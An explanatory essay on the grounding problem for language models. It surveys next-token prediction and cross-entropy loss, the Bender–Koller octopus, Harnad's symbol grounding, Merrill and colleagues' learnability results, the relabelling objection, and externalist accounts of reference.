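# Does imitating true or beautiful text yield truth or beauty? Language models and the grounding problem

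## The question, and what a language model is trained to do

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing text. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, nearly all of it by people, and adjust it until it predicts well how each passage continues. Programs built this way answer questions, tell stories and hold conversations, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what the imitation behind them can achieve. Training on true sentences might make a program truthful or only plausible, and training on good prose might make it a good writer or only a fluent one. The grounding problem is the question of whether the program's words are about anything, given that in the simplest case it has been trained only on text.

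The complaint that someone can speak well about things he does not know is at least as old as Plato's *Ion*, a short dialogue from the fourth century BC. In it, Socrates questions Ion, a rhapsode, or professional reciter of Homer. Ion recites the lines in which Nestor tells his son how to take the turn in a chariot race, then admits that a charioteer could judge them best. He makes the same concession about medicine and fishing, but insists that he does know generalship. Socrates asks why, in that case, he recites poetry instead of commanding an army. Socrates still allows that poetry can be beautiful when the poet lacks knowledge. He suggests that a god speaks through poets, much as a magnet's force passes through a chain of iron rings. His evidence is Tynnichus, who wrote one of the finest songs in Greek but nothing else worth remembering.

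Plato is harsher in Book X of the *Republic*, where he describes three couches: the single real one that a god makes, the carpenter's, and the painter's, which copies only how a couch looks from some angle. The same painter can paint a cobbler without knowing how to make a shoe. Plato criticizes Homer too, having Socrates ask which city was ever better governed because of him, and nobody can name one. A flute-player knows from use which flutes are good, and a flute-maker has correct beliefs about them because the player tells him. Plato concludes that the imitator has neither knowledge nor correct belief about whether his imitations are beautiful or bad. He will copy whatever looks beautiful to an ignorant crowd, so his ignorance spoils the beauty of his work as well as its truth.

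Jessica Moss, a scholar of Plato, points out that Plato's painter has a bed to look at, but that Plato never makes clear what a poet copies. A language model doesn't raise this difficulty, because it copies text, and the copying has an exact definition.

### Next-token prediction

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the procedure. The model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, then changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. The training text contains hundreds of billions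 of words.

Developers measure the fit with a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. At each position the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and as q approaches zero the cost grows without limit. (With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.) Now suppose that after some stretch of text people go on with token x in a proportion p(x) of cases, while the model gives it probability q(x). The average loss is then

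H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The term H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable people's continuations are in that context and does not depend on the model. The term D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] is the divergence of the model from the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the real proportions exactly. Training can therefore lower the loss only by moving q towards p, which is the precise sense in which next-token prediction is imitation. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a perfect model would produce each document as often as people write it.

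Take the sentence "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is …" and suppose that 100 documents contain it. Seventy end it with "visible", which is false, and thirty with "invisible", which is true. The best possible predictor gives the false word a probability of 0.7 and the true word 0.3. Its average loss is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), about 0.61 nats, all of it entropy. A model that gives the true word 0.9 and the false word 0.1 does well on thirty documents but badly on the other seventy, and its average loss is −(0.7 ln 0.1 + 0.3 ln 0.9), about 1.64 nats. The extra 1.03 nats are divergence, which training reduces. Even a model that gave each word 0.5 would have a lower loss, 0.69 nats. A model that gave the true word a probability of 1 would have an infinite loss.

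Sampling completions from the best predictor will produce the falsehood seven times in ten, and always choosing the most likely word will produce it every time.

Usually, though, other text comes before the sentence and changes the model's prediction. Suppose that 25 of the 100 documents are astronomy textbooks, of which 24 have the true word, and the other 75 are travel pages, of which only 6 have it. A model that can tell the two apart will give the true word a probability of 0.96 in textbooks and 0.08 on travel pages, and its average loss will fall from 0.61 nats to about 0.25. This training makes the model more truthful in textbooks but less truthful on travel pages, where the probability of "visible" rises from 0.7 to 0.92. The model has learned to track the kind of document, so it favors the truth where that kind of document is usually right. Users can exploit this through in-context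 prompting, which means putting instructions or examples into the model's input without changing its weights. Adding a textbook heading might be enough to make the true word more likely.

Removing false statements from the training text would help with the Great Wall example, but a model trained only on true statements will still make some false ones, mostly about facts that rarely appear in its training text.

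### Two intuitions about prediction

Neither truth nor beauty appears in the formula. If somebody swapped "visible" and "invisible" in all 100 documents, the same procedure would produce a model with the probabilities swapped and exactly the same loss. The loss is also lower for a dull word that people usually write next than for a fine one that they seldom do. *Moving Beyond Mimicry in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Millière's essay for the magazine Nautilus, calls such models "stochastic chameleons" because they continue the opening of a Jane Austen novel in something very like Austen's manner and respond to a few lines from the forum 4chan with abuse. He meant the phrase as a correction to "stochastic parrots", the better-known label from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, because the models do write sentences that nobody has written before. But he agreed with the critics that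 the models have "no intrinsic regard for truth or falsity".

The difficulty of prediction suggests a contrary intuition. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asks readers to imagine a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its two factors. (GPT, for generative pre-trained transformer, is OpenAI's name for its language models.) Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a program that predicts the factors from the product must factor it, which is far harder for large primes. The factors have no entropy once the product is known, so any remaining loss on them is divergence, which a better model could in principle remove. If the page gave the factors first, the program could predict the product by multiplying.

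Yudkowsky was disputing the assumption that a predictor need only be as intelligent as the writer it predicts. He did not expect the models of 2023 to factor large numbers. He also pointed out that the results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the experiment, and a news story on what happened that day. People spend hours polishing text that the model has to predict in a fixed number of computing steps. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make also takes more than the ability to make it, just as an actress can reproduce someone's blunders on stage without being prone to them herself.

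Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, with the short version of the idea, that text is a shadow of the processes that cause it and that learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever made the stronger claim that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He suggested that a good enough model could extrapolate from ordinary people to a hypothetical person of exceptional insight, and so do better than the people it learned from. In another interview with Patel in November 2025, he described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but added that the models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

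Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's post mostly agreed that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. Some objected that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular network will reach, and that Yudkowsky argued for his claim about the training task but not for his claim about what GPTs are. Both objections seem fair. A limitation that matters more for truth is that his argument gives a reason to look for knowledge inside a model, but no reason to expect the model to output it. Even if the predictor in the Great Wall example contained an accurate model of the Moon, human eyesight and the width of a wall, it would still have to assign "visible" a probability of 0.92 on a travel page, because travel pages usually continue that way.

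It is also unclear how often a model needs this knowledge. It may have to capture something about chemistry to predict a new experimental result, but to predict an error that thousands of travel pages repeat, it only has to learn what those pages usually say. If a simple method and a complex one make the same prediction, the loss is the same for both.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the process that shaped a thing is different from what goes on inside it, so a next-token predictor is not limited by definition to statistics about tokens. Evolution selected human beings for reproduction, yet they do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction. His main example is a study of how the model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that it represents the number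 of characters so far as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the line's length by a kind of rotation. Nobody could have guessed this from the loss formula. But the argument also weakens the case for Sutskever's optimism, because the formula does not guarantee that a model will form an accurate picture of the world, even though it allows for one.

### What happens after prediction

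Next-token prediction produces a base model, which few people ever talk to. Developers then shape its behaviour with examples and rewards, which is called post-training. They may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as exemplary conversations. They may also use human-feedback training, in which, as Sutskever explained to Patel in 2023, they use people's judgements to train a reward function that then scores the model's outputs automatically. Where a machine can check an answer, as with a program's tests or a formal proof, the check can supply the score, which is called a verifiable reward. The model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards a solution, the check grades the solution, and training applies the grade to every step. In late 2025 Sutskever told Patel that his impression, based on what people said on Twitter, was that developers were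 using more computing power for such reinforcement learning than for next-token prediction.

Language models now also learn from feedback, much as Plato's flute-maker learns from the player which flutes are good. Many systems also learn from images and tool use, and Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models that train on camera images, bodily states and movements together. So the loss formula exactly describes how a text-only base model is trained, but covers only part of a current chatbot's training.

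### Meaning, truth, beauty and five kinds of grounding

Truth, beauty and meaning don't always go together. "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" has a definite meaning but is false. A railway timetable can be true without being beautiful, and the beauty of the *Iliad* doesn't depend on whether Achilles existed. Meaning is the hardest of the three to test for, because marks can look meaningful without having any meaning of their own. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of ants that happen to trace words in the sand. A passer-by can read the words, and they may even be true, but the ants supplied only the shapes. The question about language models is whether their words have *intrinsic* meaning, which would be there without an outside interpreter. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad framed the "symbol grounding problem" this way in 1990, for an older kind of AI. An answer would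 not settle whether a model understands anything or has a mind.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people may mean when they say that a system needs "grounding". *Referential grounding* connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, as the word "Paris" and a map of Paris both connect to the city. *Sensorimotor grounding* connects a word to perception and bodily action, as "football" connects to the feel of a kick, the sight of a pitch and the sound of the ball. *Relational grounding* connects words to other words, so that someone learns "bachelor" partly through "unmarried" and "male". *Communicative grounding* is the work speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing, for instance by asking each other to repeat a garbled remark. *Epistemic grounding* connects language to a store of information. The standard example is MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that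 looked up a patient's symptoms in a base of facts and rules about blood infections. A chatbot that searches a database before it answers also has epistemic grounding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding bears on intrinsic meaning. They argue that the other kinds connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them connects to the world. A database entry about dogs needs a connection to dogs just as much as the word does. They apply the same argument to sensorimotor grounding, where it is least obvious because seeing a dog seems like direct contact with the world. On their view, a visual image is itself a representation, and if it is about the dog because it resembles the dog, then the resemblance is what connects the two and needs its own explanation. They allow one exception, for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely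 in the inferences they license, so a text-only model could perhaps learn the whole meaning of "and".

Not everyone accepts that the list contains the right item. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that living organisms achieve grounding by dealing with a world that matters to them, before they have any representations. On this view, language coordinates with that contact but does not create it. If this is right, an inquiry that starts by asking what a model's internal states refer to starts too late. Watching what a model writes cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept every sentence of its output and disagree only about what would make those sentences mean something.

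## The octopus and the dictionary: can meaning be learned from text alone?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) illustrates the problem he had named with the example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. If she already speaks another language, she might eventually succeed. Cryptologists have done something similar with ancient languages, but Harnad thinks they could do so only because they had a first language and experience of the world to draw on. He then supposes that she has no first language. Each string of meaningless marks she looks up leads only to more meaningless marks, so she never finds out what any of them means.

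Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. People outside can't tell his answers from a Chinese speaker's, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand them either.

Harnad's solution was to connect some words to the senses. A child who learns the word "horse" has internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, which let her tell one horse from another. She also learns to detect the features that separate horses from everything else, and the word becomes the name of whatever has those features. Once enough words are connected to the senses this way, definitions can explain others. If she can recognise horses and stripes, one sentence can explain what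 a zebra is.

He was criticizing the AI of his day, which combined symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might be good at learning the sensory features. Language models are neural networks, but a text-only one is still in the position of the dictionary user, because it receives symbols and no retinal images. Its training corpus is a much better source than a dictionary, though, which contains only definitions. The corpus includes letters, recipes, quarrels and news reports, written by people who were dealing with the world at the time.

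### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding; Bender and Koller, 2020) uses a conversation instead of a dictionary. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages using telegraphs and an underwater cable left by earlier visitors. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't visit the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. He also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. But he has never seen the things they stand for, so he couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

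O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself, pretending to be B. This works at first because A and B mostly exchanged small talk, which only requires O to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks for B's experiences and suggestions. O can't build it because he doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He remembers that B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about ropes and nails, so he sends that. A might well be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that all of the reply's meaning would come from her. Finally, a bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, and O has nothing useful to tell her. If A survives to notice, O fails the Turing test (passing for a person in a written conversation).

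Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Understanding is getting from the expression to the intent. When somebody says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. They also recognise conventional meaning, which stays the same from one use of a sentence to the next, and they assume that this too reaches outside language, since there must be some way to test a sentence against a model of the world. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

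1. A text-only model learns from form alone.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. So a text-only model cannot learn meaning.
5. A system that has not learned meaning will eventually write something that gives it away.

Premise 1 was true of GPT-2, the model that Bender and Koller tried out, but it isn't true of most systems in use now. They say that their argument does not apply to models that also learn from data in which people have marked how two texts are related, and that adding photographs could help a model learn some meaning. Even plain text is a complicated case, because programmers publish code along with unit tests, which state what the code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a model could learn something about the code's meaning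 from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They don't explain why a model couldn't learn to do that from the text as well.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Bender and Koller support mainly with more cases. In one, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asked to run a program. In another, a model trained on English text and a separate pile of photographs is shown a photograph and asked how many of the dogs are jumping. They call these tests ridiculous and say that this is the point, because the training data lack what a model would need to pass. They argue that more text wouldn't help, since people always have new things to say and O can't memorise a reply to each of them. They also cite research on how children learn, including a remark by Snow and colleagues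 that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it.

This does not support the premise strongly enough. The remark about television concerns what children learn from passive viewing, and memorising replies is only one thing a learner might do with text. Text could still carry indirect information about meaning, and finding out how much requires a different kind of argument.

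### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) challenge Premise 2 in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They think that sceptics put too much weight on reference. "Justice" has no obvious referent and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, yet both words mean something. Their best example is the postage stamp. Most people could recognise a stamp unlike any they had imagined, such as one made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or a pheromone that intelligent ants used instead of paper. Very roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that somebody will deliver the letter. If so, the meaning of "stamp" depends on the meanings of "pay", "letter" and "deliver". When credit cards became a form of payment, everybody knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them.

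Philosophers call this pattern of relations and inferences between concepts a *conceptual role*. Piantadosi and Hill think text can supply much of it, because people's concepts produced the text. A learner could work back from the text to the concepts, just as one can work back from the Moon's movements to a theory of gravity. They cite Packard and colleagues, who showed in 1980 that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a single quantity measured over time. On this view, what a model means depends on how its internal states relate to each other, and nobody can determine that from its training data or its loss function. The octopus lacks some of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but he has other parts of it. Similarly, people had only part of the role of "water" before anyone knew that it was H₂O.

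Examples such as "justice" don't count against Bender and Koller's definition, which requires a link to a communicative intent but explicitly allows intents about abstract or purely hypothetical worlds. The stamp example is more persuasive. It suggests that knowing how a concept relates to others can be enough to recognise a new instance of it, but only for somebody who, unlike Harnad's dictionary user, can already recognise a letter and a payment.

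Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the conceptual-role reply and argue that meaning requires intentions. Suppose Sita sees something in the window, takes it for a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. The object is actually a baseball bat, and everyone else assumes she meant that. Most people would still say that she said something false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise that something about the speaker has to select an interpretation, because marks on their own always allow many. The intention can be implicit, and on their account it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she used the word.

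They argue that a language model lacks even this, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses. The model does start with one vector for both, but a transformer, the usual design for language models, then recomputes each vector using the surrounding words, so the vectors for the two senses can differ. This correction doesn't defeat the general argument, because someone could interpret two separate vectors in many ways too.

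### Assertions and entailment

Whether text carries enough information to recover meaning is partly a mathematical question. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, started from unit tests. A line of code such as "assert x == 3" is informative because programmers usually write assertions that hold. They imagined a learner with the best possible supply of such evidence, able to ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. After finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which can't ask questions, then uses the representations to decide whether two expressions are equal in a given context. If the second program is always right, the learner has *emulated* the meaning of the language.

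"Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form" (Merrill et al., 2021) proves that a learner told only whether pairs of expressions are equal can represent expressions so that those with the same meaning get the same representation. The proof covers every "strongly transparent" language, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is an example, because "2+6" is 8 everywhere. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first match. The position of that string in the list becomes the representation of "2+6". Since "4+4" and "8" equal the same strings, they get the same position.

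The method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small languages out of Python programs, each language with its own hidden number M, which may be infinite. Every program contains a finite number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M. Suppose the learner has asked about programs in which n is 3, 10 and 500, and the function returned True each time. M could be infinite or it could be 501. The learner has the same evidence in both cases, so it produces the same representations. But in a program where n is 600, the function returns True if M is infinite and False if M is 501. Asking more questions only moves the failure to a larger n.

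This impossibility depends on allowing no errors over an unlimited range of programs. If n never exceeded a million, the learner could find everything it needed in about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range. The value of an expression in these languages also depends only on the surrounding text, whereas what "that dog" refers to depends on which dog is there. Merrill and colleagues expect this to make English harder than code, but they don't claim to have proved anything about natural languages.

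*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) gives a more hopeful result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the other is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. The simplest version of the proof assumes writers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose a third of them believe John has no cats, a third believe he has one, and a third believe he has two. Each can write "John has a cat", write "John has at least two cats", or stop, choosing at random among the options compatible with their belief.

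Only the two-cat writers can write "at least two cats", and they choose it with probability 1/3. The text "at least two cats, at least two cats" therefore has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, and so does "at least two cats, a cat". In the other direction the probabilities differ. "A cat, a cat" has probability 13/108, but "a cat, at least two cats" has only 4/108, because the one-cat writers can't produce it. In general, if p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, x entails y exactly when

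p(xy) = p(xx).

Real writers don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also considered "Gricean" speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice. These prefer sentences that give the reader new information and cost little effort. For them, with $ marking the end of a text, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

If x entails y, then y adds nothing after x, just as it adds nothing after itself.

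The conditions are demanding. The model must match the probabilities of the text exactly, even for a sentence followed by its repetition, which people rarely write, so training does little to make a model predict it well. The writers must write what they believe, even if it is false, and assume that the reader has taken in everything so far. Counting sentences would also be impractical. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that it would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for sentences of four words, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and about 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten words.

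Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On general collections of sentence pairs, it detected entailment well above chance, and it worked better with models that predicted text better. But the direction was the reverse of what the theory predicts. Under the theory, an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation because it is redundant, but the models generally gave it a higher probability. Sentences with "and" and "or" mostly followed the original theory. The reversal seems to happen because people repeat themselves. In the texts that Merrill and colleagues checked, between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them, while the theory allows for about one in 100,000 at most.

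So predicting text does teach a model something about entailment, contrary to the strictest reading of premise 3. It is less clear how much of this counts as learning from text alone, because the researchers used human-labelled pairs to find out which way round the test worked.

### The relabelling objection

Even a learner that recovers every relation between expressions might not know what any of them refers to. For example, a text might consist of two sentences, "a is beside b" and "b is beside c", that describe a cup, a book and a lamp, in that order on a shelf. Swapping a and c gives "c is beside b" and "b is beside a", which describes the same arrangement. Even someone who can see the shelf and knows what "beside" means can work out only that b is the book, not whether a is the cup or the lamp.

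More text resolves this ambiguity. If the cup is red, the lamp is green and the text also includes "a is red", the same person can tell that a is the cup. An enormous corpus resolves nearly all ambiguities of this kind. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" play very similar roles in English, but people write different things about them.

The repair works only if the reader knows what "red" and "beside" mean, and a reader who has only the text does not. All three sentences stay true if a is the lamp, c is the cup and "red" means green. They also stay true if a is the book, b is the lamp and c is the cup, as long as "red" means the colour of the book and "beside" means some contrived relation that links the book to the lamp and the lamp to the cup. Any of the six ways of assigning the three names to the three objects will work if the meanings of the other words change to suit.

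This holds for any text. Let π be any rearrangement of the objects in the world. Reinterpret every name that stood for an object d so that it stands for π(d), and replace every relation R with

R′ = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) is in R}.

Then R′ holds between two relabelled objects exactly when R held between the originals, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, as does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and", "every" or "some". Adding the sentence "'red' refers to red things" doesn't help, because "refers" can be reinterpreted too.

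The mathematician Max Newman made a version of this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if there are enough objects, some relation with the required structure always exists among them, so if we knew only the structure, we would know little more than how many objects there are. Hilary Putnam later used model theory to argue that even all the true sentences of a language would not determine what its words refer to.

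The objection applies to the positive results above. The arithmetic learner gives "2+6" and "8" the same position in a list, which preserves their equality, but that position need not have anything to do with the number eight. Merrill and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that if meaning is identifying things in the real world, a system without grounding plainly can't have it. The entailment formula has the same limitation, because every probability would stay the same if cats and dogs were exchanged everywhere, in both the world and the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further, noting that nothing available to a transformer determines whether its vectors encode language or "the brain activity of a fish".

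One reply is to restrict which relations count. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) compares the word representations of language models with brain scans and finds strong similarities. It argues that Newman's objection works only against the claim that *some* relation exists, and that here the same specific relation holds in both the models and the brain. This rules out contrived relations like the one that replaced "beside", but it matches a model to a brain, and something still has to connect the brain's states to coconuts. Another reply is that linking a few words directly to objects might be enough. In the shelf example, a reader who knows "beside" can work out the rest after seeing which object is a, and researchers have had some success in matching text to vision without any paired examples.

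A more basic difficulty is that Putnam's argument was about people. If it showed that a text-only model's words can't refer, it would show the same about everyone's words, since any theory of reference we write down is more text. People's words do refer, so something other than the set of true sentences must help fix what they refer to, perhaps causal contact with things or the history of a word. The objection therefore refutes the view that structure alone fixes reference, but it doesn't show that language models lack whatever else is needed.

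Piantadosi and Hill could accept all of this, since they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. But if the meaning of "cat" were only its conceptual role, people in the exchanged world would mean the same by "cat" as we do, although they would be talking about dogs.

### What became of the octopus's failures

Premise 5 makes the argument testable, and Bender and Koller ran some tests on GPT-2. They asked it to complete a story in which a survivalist advises a man with some sticks who is running from a bear. In one completion, the survivalist told the man to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, he told the man to put the sticks over his head so that his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. They also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and one gave no number. They wrote that this problem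 was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM" (language model).

Current models get the sum right and solve far harder mathematical problems. They give coherent advice about bears, suggest improvements to a catapult, and can often predict what a short program will return without running it. If the octopus thought experiment is taken as a forecast of what chatbots would be unable to write, the forecast was wrong. A text-only model still can't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, because it can't see them.

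The philosophical claim is harder to refute, partly because few current models have learned only by predicting text, so their skill at arithmetic doesn't show what they could have learned from text alone. O also heard only two castaways chatting, while a model's training text includes many descriptions of coconuts, ropes and bears. Bender and Koller hold that the amount of text makes no difference in principle, but it clearly makes a large difference to how long O could keep up the pretence.

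The other reason is that someone who agrees with Searle never expected the outputs to show that the machine doesn't understand. The man in the room passes every written test. Premises 1 to 4 can be true even if premise 5 is false, and in that case nothing a model writes could count against them. This protects the conclusion but makes it less informative, because it no longer predicts what models can do.

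A more careful test of performance would not close this gap. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose comparing what a system's symbols stand for with a standard the auditor declares in advance. Such an audit can find faults that an ordinary test would miss, as when an agent in their small simulated world interprets individual words correctly but fails on an unfamiliar combination. But they concede that agreement with the standard might show only that the system conforms to the analyst's assignment of meanings, leaving open whether that assignment captures the system's own content. The relabelling objection makes it hard to see how agreement could show more.

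In *Language writ large*, an article written as a dialogue with ChatGPT-4, Harnad (2025) accepts that language models have done much better than he expected, but he still denies that they understand and maintains that their words lack direct sensorimotor grounding. His problem concerns only content words such as "cat", which make up at least 95% of the vocabulary, because function words such as "if" don't name anything we could point to. He explains the models' success with what he calls hunches about constraints built into language itself, which emerge when a model learns from enough of it. For example, sentences may, in very large numbers, come to resemble what they describe, and a network may learn to separate categories much as human perception does. If sentences do resemble the world, text contains more information about things than the dictionary case suggests, although Harnad would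 still deny that this is understanding.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They draw a diagram with two routes from a person's question to claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults and interprets what other people have written, and can check it against experience. On the model route, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. The model has no experience of the world and works with content that people have already grounded. Floridi and colleagues count a model as reliable on a question when a well-informed person could have reached each of its claims from good sources.

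This describes well how a model can be useful whether or not its words mean anything to it. It is weaker as an argument that they mean nothing to the model, because the diagram assigns interpretation to the user from the start. People also rely on others' contact with the world. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people who know him only from books can still talk about him.

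## The name "Peano": do a model's words refer to things?

If books are enough to let people talk about Napoleon, then people can acquire a name by reading. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask whether a language model can acquire names the same way. Their example again uses the ants in the sand, whose track now happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same time, a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class.

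Luke is wrong. Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician who wrote down axioms for arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved, roughly, that no consistent set of such axioms can settle every question about numbers. Still, Luke said something false about Peano, whereas the ants said nothing about anyone. Suppose a language model trains on the text that misled Luke and then produces the same sentence. Its output might refer to Peano, as Luke's message did, or it might refer to no one, like the ants' pattern in the sand.

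Luke can refer to Peano without knowing who he was, so such knowledge can't be what separates Luke from the ants. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of the single sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". What he believes about Peano is false of Peano and true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Luke would still be talking about Peano even if he were also wrong that people in 1931 called the man "Peano". To make this point, Mandelkern and Linzen adapt an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke and suppose that both men went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and that later generations renamed them.

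### Names with a history

*Externalism* is the view that what a word refers to depends on its history and surroundings, not only on what the speaker knows. In Kripke's version, somebody introduces a name, as parents do when they name a baby, and other people pick it up and pass it on. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke got the name through a chain of uses that goes back to Peano. This account is idealised, since many words have no single moment of origin.

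Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words such as "water". He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which nobody could tell from H₂O without chemistry. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for. Putnam also pointed out that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. The word's history connects it to beeches, and she uses it for whatever tree experts use it for.

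These cases undercut the argument that a model's words can't refer because the model receives only form. People had already used the forms in its training text to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history can fix what the forms refer to even if the model has no access to it. Luke has no access to the history of the name "Peano" either. He thinks it leads back to the man who proved incompleteness, when it actually leads back to Peano.

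An externalist can therefore accept the relabelling objection that no amount of text determines what its words refer to. Suppose one model learned from everything written on Earth before chemistry, and another learned from the same writings on Twin Earth. The two models could have identical weights, but "water" in their outputs would refer to different liquids, if it referred to anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen say that they have no decisive argument that a model's words refer to things. Their claim is only about words, and they leave open whether the model itself refers to anything when it produces them. They think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community in the way that connects its words to the community's history. They count models' ability to converse in fairly ordinary ways as some evidence of membership. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences,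 for instance from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but language models learn connections between words better than anything else.

They end with the case of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and lets him reply through his brainwaves. In time he writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. The case shows that isolation from the world does not rule out reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because our willingness to count Izzy as a speaker may depend on his being a human who wants to get out.

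### Water and oxygen

Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history cannot by itself fix its reference. He relies on a theory of explanation in which "why" questions always contain a contrast. His example is paresis, a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis. If John has paresis and José and Maryan don't, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis, even though most people who have that never develop paresis. A good answer has to cite something present in one case and absent in the other.

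History explains why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because there was no XYZ on Earth for people to talk about. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since everyone who has used it in the presence of H₂O has also used it in the presence of oxygen.

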